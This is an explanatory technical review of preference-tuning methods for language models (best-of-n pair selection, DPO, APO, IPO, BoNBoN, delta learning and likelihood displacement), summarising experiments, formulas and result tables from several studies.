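They tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had received only Tulu 3's instruction tuning. For each prompt, they collected five responses from existing datasets and other models, then used a reward model to label them best, high, medium, low and worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7% before preference tuning.

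| Preferred and rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best and low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best and medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best and high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High and worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium and worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low and worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Improving the preferred response also widens the reward gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate these effects. When the average gap stayed near 3.5, better preferred responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. Cutting the gap from 3.54 to 1.92 with the same preferred responses lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points.

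Other benchmarks changed less, and some scores fell. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, every version tuned on Open Assistant 2 scored below the untuned model's 74.3%. The version tuned on the best preferred and worst rejected responses scored 72.3%, and the version tuned on low-quality preferred responses scored 66.5%.

Pan and colleagues also replaced some of the data with pairs whose rejected responses were on-policy. A 10% share of on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. A 20% share did no better, and the researchers didn't test larger shares.

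When every rejected response comes from the model in training and β is small, their theory predicts that DPO will behave much like supervised training on the preferred responses (the simplest form of distillation) with a KL penalty. This form of DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% on Open Assistant 2, compared with 35.8% and 18.7% for supervised training.

With the best sample always preferred, the choice of rejected response changed the win rate by three points in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment and by more than 20 in Xiao and colleagues' table. Most of the larger range comes from extreme samples. Between μ − 2σ and μ, the rejected response made less than one point of difference in Xiao and colleagues' table, which matches Pan and colleagues' result. Pan and colleagues' worst response was only the lowest of five, so they never tested the extreme samples that lowered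 the win rate in Xiao and colleagues' table.

This may also explain why best-versus-worst and best-versus-random pairs performed about equally well in a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues, which Pan and colleagues cite. With few samples, both methods usually choose a rejected response from the range where the choice matters little. With hundreds of samples, a random rejected response would usually still fall in that range, while the worst one would not. Xiao and colleagues didn't test random rejected responses, but their results suggest that these would be safer when n is large.

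The experiments also differ in what "best" means. Xiao and colleagues compared a model's own samples, so their best response is one the model could already produce. Pan and colleagues used responses from other sources, and the best of these may have been better than what the model usually produces. The results from Pan and colleagues therefore support using high-quality responses in general, but don't show how many samples a developer should draw.

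### What does a reward model learn from best-of-n pairs?

A developer can also use the pairs to train a reward model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse the case where the preferred response is the best of n and the rejected response is an independent draw. With unlimited data, the learned reward is

log(πw(y | x) / πl(y | x))

plus a constant for each prompt. This is the reward implied by Pan and colleagues' formula. Pan and colleagues emphasise that they don't assume Bradley-Terry preferences, but Pukdee and colleagues point out that independent draws always produce pairs that fit the Bradley-Terry model, so the assumption is already built in.

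With continuous rewards, the learned reward is, up to a constant, (n − 1) log Q, which is n − 1 times the log-quantile reward that best-of-n sampling maximises. If the rejected response is instead an independent worst-of-n draw, the learned reward is (n − 1) log(Q/(1 − Q)). Both learned rewards rank responses correctly, but the gaps between responses depend on n and the initial model, not on how far apart the true rewards are.

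The table below shows our calculation for the four responses, with an independent rejected response. The last two rows show how often two particular responses appear as a pair, after removing pairs of identical responses.

| | True reward | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of B over A | 1 | 1.10 | 2.71 | 11.09 |
| Margin of C over B | 1 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 6.49 |
| Margin of D over C | 8 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 4.59 |
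| Pairs comparing A and B | | 8.3% | 2.1% | 0.0005% |
| Pairs comparing B and C | | 16.7% | 10.4% | 0.3% |

D's true advantage over C is the largest of the three margins, but the learned reward makes it the smallest.

Increasing n widens every margin, roughly in proportion to n. Wider margins help because a reward model trained on limited data has errors, and an error reverses a ranking only if it is larger than the margin. But as n grows, almost every pair contains D, so few pairs compare the other responses with one another. If the rejected response is the worst of n, nearly all pairs eventually compare D with A.

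Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity they call connectivity. It is low when two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree on the comparisons used for testing. In the worst case, connectivity shrinks exponentially with n, while margins grow linearly. Their accuracy bound combines the two effects but contains unknown constants, so a developer can't use it to choose n.

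The learned reward also has no finite optimum when both responses come from the same n draws. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the reward is bounded, its margins approach those of the independent case as n grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(n − 1) for best-versus-random pairs and exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs.

### How many samples for a reward model?

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a developer should use a larger n when preference labels are scarce. When labels are cheap and generating responses is the main cost, they recommend a smaller n and more pairs. They first tested this on an artificial problem with 16 possible responses. With few pairs, larger n gave better accuracy, but from 8,192 pairs onward n = 2 was at least as good. With 131,072 pairs, the accuracy for n = 2 was up to 10 percentage points higher than for n = 8.

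They then trained reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers to UltraFeedback prompts. A stronger reward model provided the labels and defined the correct ranking for the test. With best-versus-random pairs, 2,048 pairs at n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at n = 2. The first needs 32,768 generated responses and the second 16,384. In this experiment, accuracy with a smaller n caught up to accuracy with a larger n as the number of pairs grew, but never exceeded it.

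Best-versus-worst pairs did better than best-versus-random pairs when there were few pairs, and about the same when there were many. This fits an earlier finding that Pukdee and colleagues cite from Pace and colleagues' 2024 paper on West-of-N, a method that trains reward models on the best and worst responses in a pool.

The advice to use a larger n when labels are scarce depends on how much work each label takes. Pukdee and colleagues say that an annotator can find the best of n responses with about log₂ n pairwise comparisons, but log₂ n is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons. In the example above, choosing the preferred responses would take 30,720 comparisons at n = 16 and 8,192 at n = 2. A larger n therefore saves effort only if picking the best of 16 is much easier than making 15 separate comparisons. That may be true for images that a person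 can scan at a glance, but is less likely for long answers.

Developers can also change which responses they sample. The learned margin between two responses grows faster with n when more of the initial model's responses fall between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by making responses in a chosen reward range more or less common, using 512 best-versus-random pairs per dataset and n = 4. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones hurt it. They had predicted this because mediocre answers fall between harmful and acceptable ones. On school mathematics, removing middling responses helped. This fits the theory less directly, and they explained it after the experiment by comparing the reward distributions.

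### Why the two uses can call for different pairs

A reward model has to rank whatever responses it is given, so it performs worse if its training data never compares ordinary ones. A tuned model only has to generate good responses, so ranking two poor ones in the wrong order matters little if it rarely generates either. A dataset that never compares A and B may therefore be adequate for DPO but inadequate for a reward model.

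In practice, though, larger samples harmed direct tuning but not the reward models trained on UltraFeedback. This is at least partly because the studies tested different ranges of n. Pukdee and colleagues went no higher than 16 on that dataset, while Xiao and colleagues saw a decline on Llama 3 8B Instruct only somewhere between 20 and 60 samples. Pukdee and colleagues also trained just a single layer on top of a frozen language model, and a single layer has less capacity to overfit unusual responses than a model whose parameters can all change.

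The DPO recipe also differs in that an existing reward model supplies the labels with little compute, so generation is the bottleneck. If Pukdee and colleagues' rule carries over to direct tuning, a developer should draw a few samples on each of many prompts instead of hundreds on fewer prompts. Xiao and colleagues used the same prompts for every value of n, so their results can't show whether 200 samples per prompt are a better use of the budget than five samples on 40 times as many prompts.

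## What if the preferred response is worse than the model's own?

A preferred response can be worse than what the model would have written itself. This is a particular risk with public datasets, because other models wrote the responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give an example in which the preferred responses score 8 out of 10, the rejected ones score 6, and the model in training usually scores 9. Making the 8s more likely could make the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct, based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers.

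### When should a preferred response become more likely?

The solution to the penalised objective multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(reward/β)/Z, so a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z. For the four responses A to D, this threshold is 4.13 at β = 10 and 8.61 at β = 1. It is never lower than the initial model's mean reward, which is 3.25 here. If rewards are scores out of ten and the initial model averages 9, training should make a response scoring 8 less likely, even if it was preferred to one scoring 6.

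DPO can't reliably find this solution when the data contains only 8s and 6s, because its loss compares only those two. Training can lower that loss by raising the probability of the 8 and lowering that of the 6, by raising both but the 8 more, or by lowering both but the 6 more. The last case is common in practice.

### Two losses that fix the direction

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose choosing the direction in advance, with a family of losses called Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). Let u be β log(π/π0) for a given response, which is zero before training, and let w and l mark the preferred and rejected responses. The loss they call APO-zero is

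−σ(u_w) + σ(u_l)

It falls when the preferred response becomes more likely than under π0 and when the rejected one becomes less likely. This suits pairs whose preferred response is better than the model's own. For pairs whose preferred response is worse, they propose APO-down:

σ(u_w) − σ(u_w − u_l)

Here the first term falls as the preferred response becomes less likely. The second term falls as the gap between the two responses widens, so the likelihood of the rejected response has to drop more than that of the preferred one.

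We calculate that if u_w and u_l could move independently, APO-down would first lower only u_l and then lower both, with u_w always falling less than half as far as u_l. The β = 10 solution for the four responses also lowers the probabilities of both C and A, in favour of D. But APO-down doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that the pair loses, so a developer who uses it is relying on the model's other responses being better.

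### Four datasets and five losses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested both losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

- **Revisions:** the model's own answer is the rejected response, and GPT-4-turbo edits it lightly to make the preferred one. They call this method CLAIR.
- **On-policy pairs:** GPT-4-turbo picks the better of two answers from the model.
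- **Off-policy pairs:** other models wrote both answers, and the preference comes from UltraFeedback's existing judgments.
- **Stronger answers:** the model's own answer is the rejected response, and GPT-4-turbo writes the preferred one from scratch.

In one revision, GPT-4-turbo kept the outline of an answer about a table of restaurants but corrected its count of Paris restaurants from two to three.

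They trained on each dataset with DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, supervised training on the preferred responses, and a paired version of KTO (an earlier loss that also pushes up the preferred response's probability). The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The untuned model scored about 41% on it. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints from each training run. The first number in each cell is for the June 2024 version of the test, and the second is for the August version.

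| | Revisions | On-policy | Off-policy | Stronger answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.7, +2.8 | +0.6, +2.7 | −0.7, +2.9 | −6.9, −4.4 |
| Paired KTO | +0.8, +2.9 | −0.5, +1.1 | −2.9, +1.2 | −5.2, +0.5 |
| Supervised | −0.9, +0.9 | −0.9, +2.6 | −1.6, +0.4 | +0.5, +2.7 |
| APO-zero | +2.9, +4.4 | 0.0, +2.2 | −2.0, +1.3 | −2.7, −12.0 |
| APO-down | −5.2, −3.6 | +1.6, +3.1 | +0.6, +3.5 | −12.5, +0.2 |

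Revisions with APO-zero gave the best result. The best checkpoint gained 7.65 points on the June version, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. That figure is optimistic because the checkpoint was chosen from 18 by its score on the same test. The June figures for supervised training also look unreliable, because the reported best checkpoint on off-policy pairs is worse than the average one, which is impossible.

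The off-policy column tests the 9-8-6 example most directly, since most of its preferred responses came from weaker models. The three losses that raise the preferred response's probability (APO-zero, paired KTO and supervised training) did worse than DPO and APO-down on both versions of the test. They also did worse on AlpacaEval 2, where APO-down gained 2.4 points and DPO 2.9, while APO-zero lost 2.4, paired KTO 5.7 and supervised training 22.3. When the preferred responses were revisions, which are usually better than the model's own answers, APO-down made the model worse.

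For on-policy pairs, the choice is less clear. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero, which had the best single checkpoint, but APO-down did better on average. The winner of two samples from the same model is only slightly better than the model's usual answer, so it is not obvious whether training should make the winner more or less likely.

GPT-4-turbo produced the preferred responses in both the revisions and the stronger answers, yet the stronger answers harmed the model under most of the losses that use pairs. Supervised training on the stronger answers worked better than supervised training on the revisions, so their quality wasn't the problem. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame irrelevant differences within the pairs. A revision shared 43% of its words and word fragments with the answer it replaced, and a stronger answer only 24%. But the off-policy pairs shared just 18% and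 harmed the model much less, so perhaps the consistency of the differences matters more than their number. When GPT-4-turbo's own answer is always the preferred one, any characteristic feature of its style predicts which response is preferred.

### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Developers may not need good responses at all if a preferred response can be useful despite being worse than the model's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between paired responses can improve a model even when imitating the preferred response would harm it.

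One experiment kept only the UltraFeedback responses written by models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Supervised training on the preferred responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same preferred responses, each paired with a rejected one, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

Next they tested a countable difference, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially averaged 5.9 per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two increased it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers left it almost unchanged. The model learned from the difference whether to use more or fewer headings, but not how many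 to use.

In a third test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, even though the preferred responses were no better than what it could already write. With the preference reversed, the average fell to 63.2 instead. Both changes are small but in the predicted direction.

Their largest experiment replaced the preference data in Tulu 3. The original recipe takes responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and has GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues used one small model for every preferred response and a smaller model from the same family for every rejected one, with no judge. They tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model that had received only supervised training, and averaged 11 benchmarks:

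| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tulu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | | 63.0 |

The best pair matched the original data, but Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with Tulu's 31.2. Good examples could therefore explain Tulu's improvement to 42.6 there. The 1.5B model provides a cleaner test because it scored lower than Tulu on the GSM8K mathematics problems, 66.2 compared with 76.0, and Tulu still improved to 79.8 after tuning.

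### How can a difference help when neither response is worth copying?

Geng and colleagues study this question in logistic regression, where a model is a direction in d-dimensional space and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Two teacher models label each example, and training moves a student model toward the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's. On average, each update points along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's.

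The better teacher is closer to the correct direction, so the difference points partly toward it, however poor both teachers are. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Let α0, αc and αr be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the correct direction. Training helps at first if

(αc − αr)(1 − α0²) > α0 · overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and randomly chosen teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues prove that at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student once d exceeds 2,000.

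The theorem doesn't explain why imitation fails, though. In the same example, we calculate that learning from the difference between the two teachers can raise accuracy to at most 80.2%, while imitating the better teacher and stopping at the right moment would reach 81.8%. Learning from the difference does better only if the teachers share most of their errors, because shared errors cancel. If their error directions had a correlation of 0.95, it could raise accuracy to 82.6%.

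Suppose the preferred response scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for tone, the rejected one scores 6 and 5, and the model's own answers score 9 on both. Imitating the preferred response would make the model worse in both accuracy and tone. But the preferred response differs from the rejected one only in being more accurate, so the difference between them still points toward improvement.

So the warning from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues is compatible with the hypothesis. A preferred response that is worse than the model's own does harm when the loss makes that response more likely, but it can help when the loss uses only its comparison with the rejected response. Both groups tuned Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback responses that came mostly or entirely from weaker models, and both found that DPO did better than supervised training.

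### How good does the preferred response need to be?

Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models to separate the effect of the difference in quality between paired responses from the effect of the responses' own quality. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Tulu's results improved as the average difference in rating grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the preferred responses helped until they came from a model about as good as Tulu, but had little effect beyond that.

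Training Tulu to prefer the 72B model's responses over the 32B model's made it worse, as did training it to prefer them over the 14B model's. In both cases, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tulu was learning to avoid good behaviour, because both responses were much better than its own. This is the reverse of the 9-8-6 example. APO-zero would be the natural remedy, but Geng and colleagues used DPO for these pairings.

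Geng and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with that of Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the preferred response matters most. Both groups started from Tulu 3's supervised model. Pan and colleagues reached 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2 by pairing the best responses with the worst. Geng and colleagues reached 36.1% by preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to the 1.5B model's, even though the 3B model scores only 17.8%. On UltraFeedback, even Pan and colleagues' low-quality preferred responses doubled the untuned model's score. The two studies used different prompts and amounts of data, so the near tie could be a coincidence. Still, good preferred responses may be only one way to get a useful difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

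Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that the strength of the models that write the responses matters little. They divided UltraFeedback by whether strong, middling or weak models wrote the responses, then used DPO to tune the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 separately on 10,000 prompts from each group. The average score rose from 56.8 before tuning to 57.3 with responses from strong models, 58.1 with those from middling models and 57.5 with those from weak models.

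Geng and colleagues conclude that the choice of which response to prefer matters more than the quality of the responses. Their direct evidence that the choice matters is relatively weak. Scoring the UltraFeedback responses separately on several qualities and averaging the scores gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for a single overall score. That difference is about as small as the one between strong and middling models. They also found that changing some of the labels had little effect. When GPT-4o relabelled their best dataset, it agreed with the model-size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and Tulu's average fell only from 63.4 to 62.9.

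### Does the result hold up on reasoning tasks?

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tuned Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. Supervised training on solutions from a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, s1-7B, lowered its performance. But DPO with those solutions as the preferred responses, and solutions from the 3-billion-parameter s1-3B as the rejected ones, improved its performance about as much as DPO on verified solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model.

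They also varied which solutions were correct, using pairs from a single 4-billion-parameter model. The untuned model scored about 71.1% on mathematics. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, and preferring one incorrect solution to another raised it to 71.9%. Even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones gave some improvement. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. But since even reversed pairs helped, part of the gain may come from DPO training in general. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reversed pairs made the model worse.

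Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, combined differences from several model families. They trained a separate set of small weight changes for each pair of weak models, then merged the sets into Qwen3-8B. The best single pair raised the model's average score on reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points, and merging three pairs raised it by 6.8. Training on the datasets one after another left the model worse than before tuning, so how the differences are combined also matters.

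### What else differs between the two responses?

A pair of models differs in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this matters when the same model always writes the preferred response. Suppose a feature such as bold text appears in a share p_w of the preferred model's responses and p_l of the rejected model's. A guess based on that feature alone then identifies the preferred response with accuracy

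1/2 + |p_w − p_l|/2

If a stylistic feature appears in 90% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones, choosing the response with that feature, and guessing when both or neither have it, picks the preferred response 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this accuracy, so DPO can lower its loss by learning the style of one model. If many models write responses and a judge chooses between them, each style wins some comparisons and loses others.

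In their experiments, training on a dataset built with many models and a judge raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points. Datasets built from a single pair of models changed it by −0.1 points on average. In one of these, which paired preferred responses from Qwen3-4B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, the preferred response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged dataset. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge gave better results than a single pair for three of the four models they tuned, but the gains were well below those from the judged data.

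These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where training on weak pairs gave an average score of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original judged data. The student's size may explain some of the conflict. In several of Curci and colleagues' pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, both models were far larger than the student. These pairs resemble the ones that had harmed Tulu. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against labelling pairs by model size than against learning from weak responses. Curci and colleagues also didn't retrain with the stylistic differences removed, so they haven't shown that style caused the poor results.

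Developers have used such pairs in full-scale training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes judged pairs that worked poorly because all the responses were too good to differ much. Making the rejected responses worse helped, and combining judged pairs with pairs labelled by model size worked better than using either alone. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs made the model less accurate until the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance work among its parts. They didn't see this problem in a model without such parts.

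The preferred response can also be the worse of the two on qualities that nobody was trying to change. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to trick into unsafe answers, and training Tulu to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's reduced its average resistance to such attacks from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tulu learned this weakness from the pair, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B is harder to trick than the 1B model, and training Tulu to prefer its responses still reduced resistance to 82.0%. The original Tulu 3 data reduced it to 79.1%, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible.

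## How does the training loss change where the model ends up?

Most of the experiments above used DPO, but training on the same pairs with other losses can produce quite different models. Suppose a developer makes every possible pair from responses A, B, C and D, always preferring the one with the higher reward. The table shows the result of perfect training on these six pairs under three losses, if training could change each response's probability separately. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) trains toward a fixed margin, here 1.

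| | Initial model | Supervised, preferred responses only | IPO, margin 1 | DPO, any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 25% | 0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| B (reward 1) | 25% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| C (reward 2) | 25% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 0% |
| D (reward 10) | 25% | 50.0% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Win rate over π0 | 50% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 87.5% |

Supervised training reproduces how often each response wins. DPO ends with D alone, and IPO stays closest to the initial model. In this section, "margin" means the gap in log-probability relative to the initial model:

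m = log[π(yw | x)/π0(yw | x)] − log[π(yl | x)/π0(yl | x)]

### The DPO gradient

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βm). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and π0 doesn't change during training, so the gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−βm) · [∇log π(yw | x) − ∇log π(yl | x)]

Each training step moves against this gradient, pushing the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−βm) scales this push. It is 1/2 before training, rises toward 1 if the model's log-ratios order the pair wrongly, and falls toward 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

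Only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities affects the loss. If C is preferred to A, a model that gives C 50% of the time and A 5% has the same loss as one that gives C 10% of the time and A 1%. The second model gives B or D the other 89% of the time, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on which.

### Why the margin has no limit

If the preferred response wins a share p of comparisons with the rejected one, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest where σ(βm) = p, which means

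m = log[p/(1 − p)] / β

At β = 0.1, the best margin is 22 when p is 90%, 46 when it is 99% and 69 when it is 99.9%. When the preferred response always wins, there is no best margin, because the loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 10, 0.007 at 50 and 0.00005 at 100.

In best-versus-worst pairs, the preferred response always wins, so β no longer limits how far the model moves from π0 and only affects how quickly the gradient shrinks. Noisy annotators don't fully solve this problem, because a language model has so many possible responses that a particular pair usually appears in the data once, with one label, and the preferred response has then won every recorded comparison.

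In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified this weakness and proposed IPO in response. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they showed in a small synthetic test that DPO could overfit and IPO could avoid overfitting.

### A fixed margin

The IPO loss for a pair is

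(m − 1/(2β))²

The loss now penalises a margin above 1/(2β) as much as one equally far below it, so the margins stop growing even if the preferred response always wins. In the example, the margin can't be 1 for every pair, because putting B one above A and C one above B would put C two above A. The squared loss is lowest when neighbouring responses are 0.5 apart.

Azar and colleagues derived the IPO loss from the usual penalised objective by replacing the reward with the probability that a response beats another, randomly drawn response. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) write out the version in which the other response comes from the initial model. If the better response always wins, the optimum is the win-rate-maximising exp(cQ) model, with c = 1/β. IPO on ordinary pairs from π0 therefore directly targets improvement over the initial model, and the fixed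 margin determines how large that improvement is.

Hu and colleagues object that both DPO and IPO apply the same pressure on every prompt. They consider an initial model that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. An ideal model gives responses in proportion to how much people prefer them. Under mild assumptions, they prove that minimising either loss cannot bring the model closer to the ideal on the poor prompts without moving it away on the others. A developer who wants improvement only where the initial model is weak would have to choose which prompts to train on. The objection applies to the shared objective as well as to these losses, because RLHF's exact solution also sharpens an already ideal model.

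### Can a fixed margin produce best-of-n?

Gui and colleagues wanted a loss that uses the worst sample as well as the best one and still trains the model toward best-of-n. They reasoned that a model matching best-of-n must have a particular average margin, so they set IPO's fixed value to that average.

Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by nQ^(n−1), so the margin between the best and worst of n draws is

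(n − 1) · (log Q of the best − log Q of the worst)

The average of log Q is −1/n for the best draw and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average margin is therefore

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18.2 for n = 8. The developer no longer has to choose β, because n determines it.

Gui and colleagues' theorem shows only that best-of-n has the right margin on average. They state that best-of-n also minimises the resulting loss, but a squared loss penalises variation around the average too, and the margins vary a lot under best-of-n. For n = 2, the untrained model has a margin of 0 on every pair and a loss of 1. We calculate that an exact best-of-2 model has the same average loss. The minimum is 1/3, at π0 · exp(2Q), which has a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2.

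The mismatch is larger for n = 8, where the untrained model has a loss of 329 and best-of-8 has a loss of 74. A model can reach an average loss of only 2.6 by favouring all responses above the initial model's median equally and making those below it 76 million times less likely by comparison. In 99.2% of sets of eight draws, the best is above the median and the worst is below it, so this model has exactly the right margin. However, it beats the initial model 75% of the time, while best-of-8 does so 88.9% of the time. Judged by the loss alone, drawing from the better half of the initial model's range is therefore a better target than best-of-8.

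### The BoNBoN experiment

BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues recommend, adds supervised training on the best samples to this loss:

α · (supervised loss) + (1 − α) · (IPO loss)

The supervised part of the loss has best-of-n as its optimum, but with α = 0.005 it is far too weak to change the calculation above. In practice, it serves to keep the model from widening the margin by making both responses less likely. Whether the trained model resembles best-of-n therefore has to be tested experimentally.

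The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on two tasks: single-turn dialogue, with about 107,000 training dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and summarising Reddit posts, with about 93,000 training examples. For each task, the initial model was Pythia-2.8B trained on the human-preferred responses in the dataset. An off-the-shelf reward model served as the ground truth. It replaced the human labels, picked the best and worst samples, and scored the finished models.

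Gui and colleagues trained models with several losses on the same data, the best and worst of eight samples per prompt. They also ran DPO and IPO on the original datasets, and tried several values of β for each method. They compared the models' win rates over the initial model with two measures of unwanted change, the estimated KL divergence and the average response length.

- **Supervised training on the best of eight** improved the win rate only marginally.
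- **DPO and IPO on the best and worst of eight** reached high win rates, but only with much larger changes to the model. IPO tended to make very long responses more likely.
- **DPO and IPO on the original pairs** did worse than the same losses on the model's own samples.
- **BoNBoN** had the best win rate for a given divergence or length, and came closest to best-of-n sampling itself.

On dialogue, the BoNBoN model for n = 8 won about 85% of the time, which is closer to best-of-8's 88.9% than to the above-median model's 75%. So training doesn't seem to have reached the minimum of its loss, which may have helped in this case. Gui and colleagues also tried multiplying and dividing β by five. The resulting models had either substantially lower win rates or substantially longer responses, which supports the value of β they had derived.

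The experiment shows that the loss matters even when the data stays the same. It is weaker evidence that BoNBoN improves a model, because the same reward model chose the training data and determined the win rates. There were no human judges or tests of other abilities. High win rates over a weak initial model also don't imply good answers. For example, when asked whether the world is flat or round, the BoNBoN model began by calling it flat "to a great extent". In Amini and colleagues' film-review test, BoNBoN did much worse than DPO on win rate and KL divergence.

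### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Gui and colleagues suspected that IPO produced long responses because it had lowered the probability of both responses in each pair, which shifted probability to other responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also points out that, in DPO and IPO, controlling the ratio of two responses' probabilities doesn't keep either probability close to its starting value.

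*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the training loss. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Some displacement is correct, as with C in the β = 10 solution.

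To see how little it takes, they trained models on a single prompt that gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed, with one-word answers. After supervised training on the preferred words, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, ten times for each pair of words. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
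|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

Many of the gains were harmless, because the model switched to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. But a model trained to say "No" instead of "Never" often became much more likely to say "Yes". Razin and colleagues saw similar results with IPO and with models trained without the supervised round.

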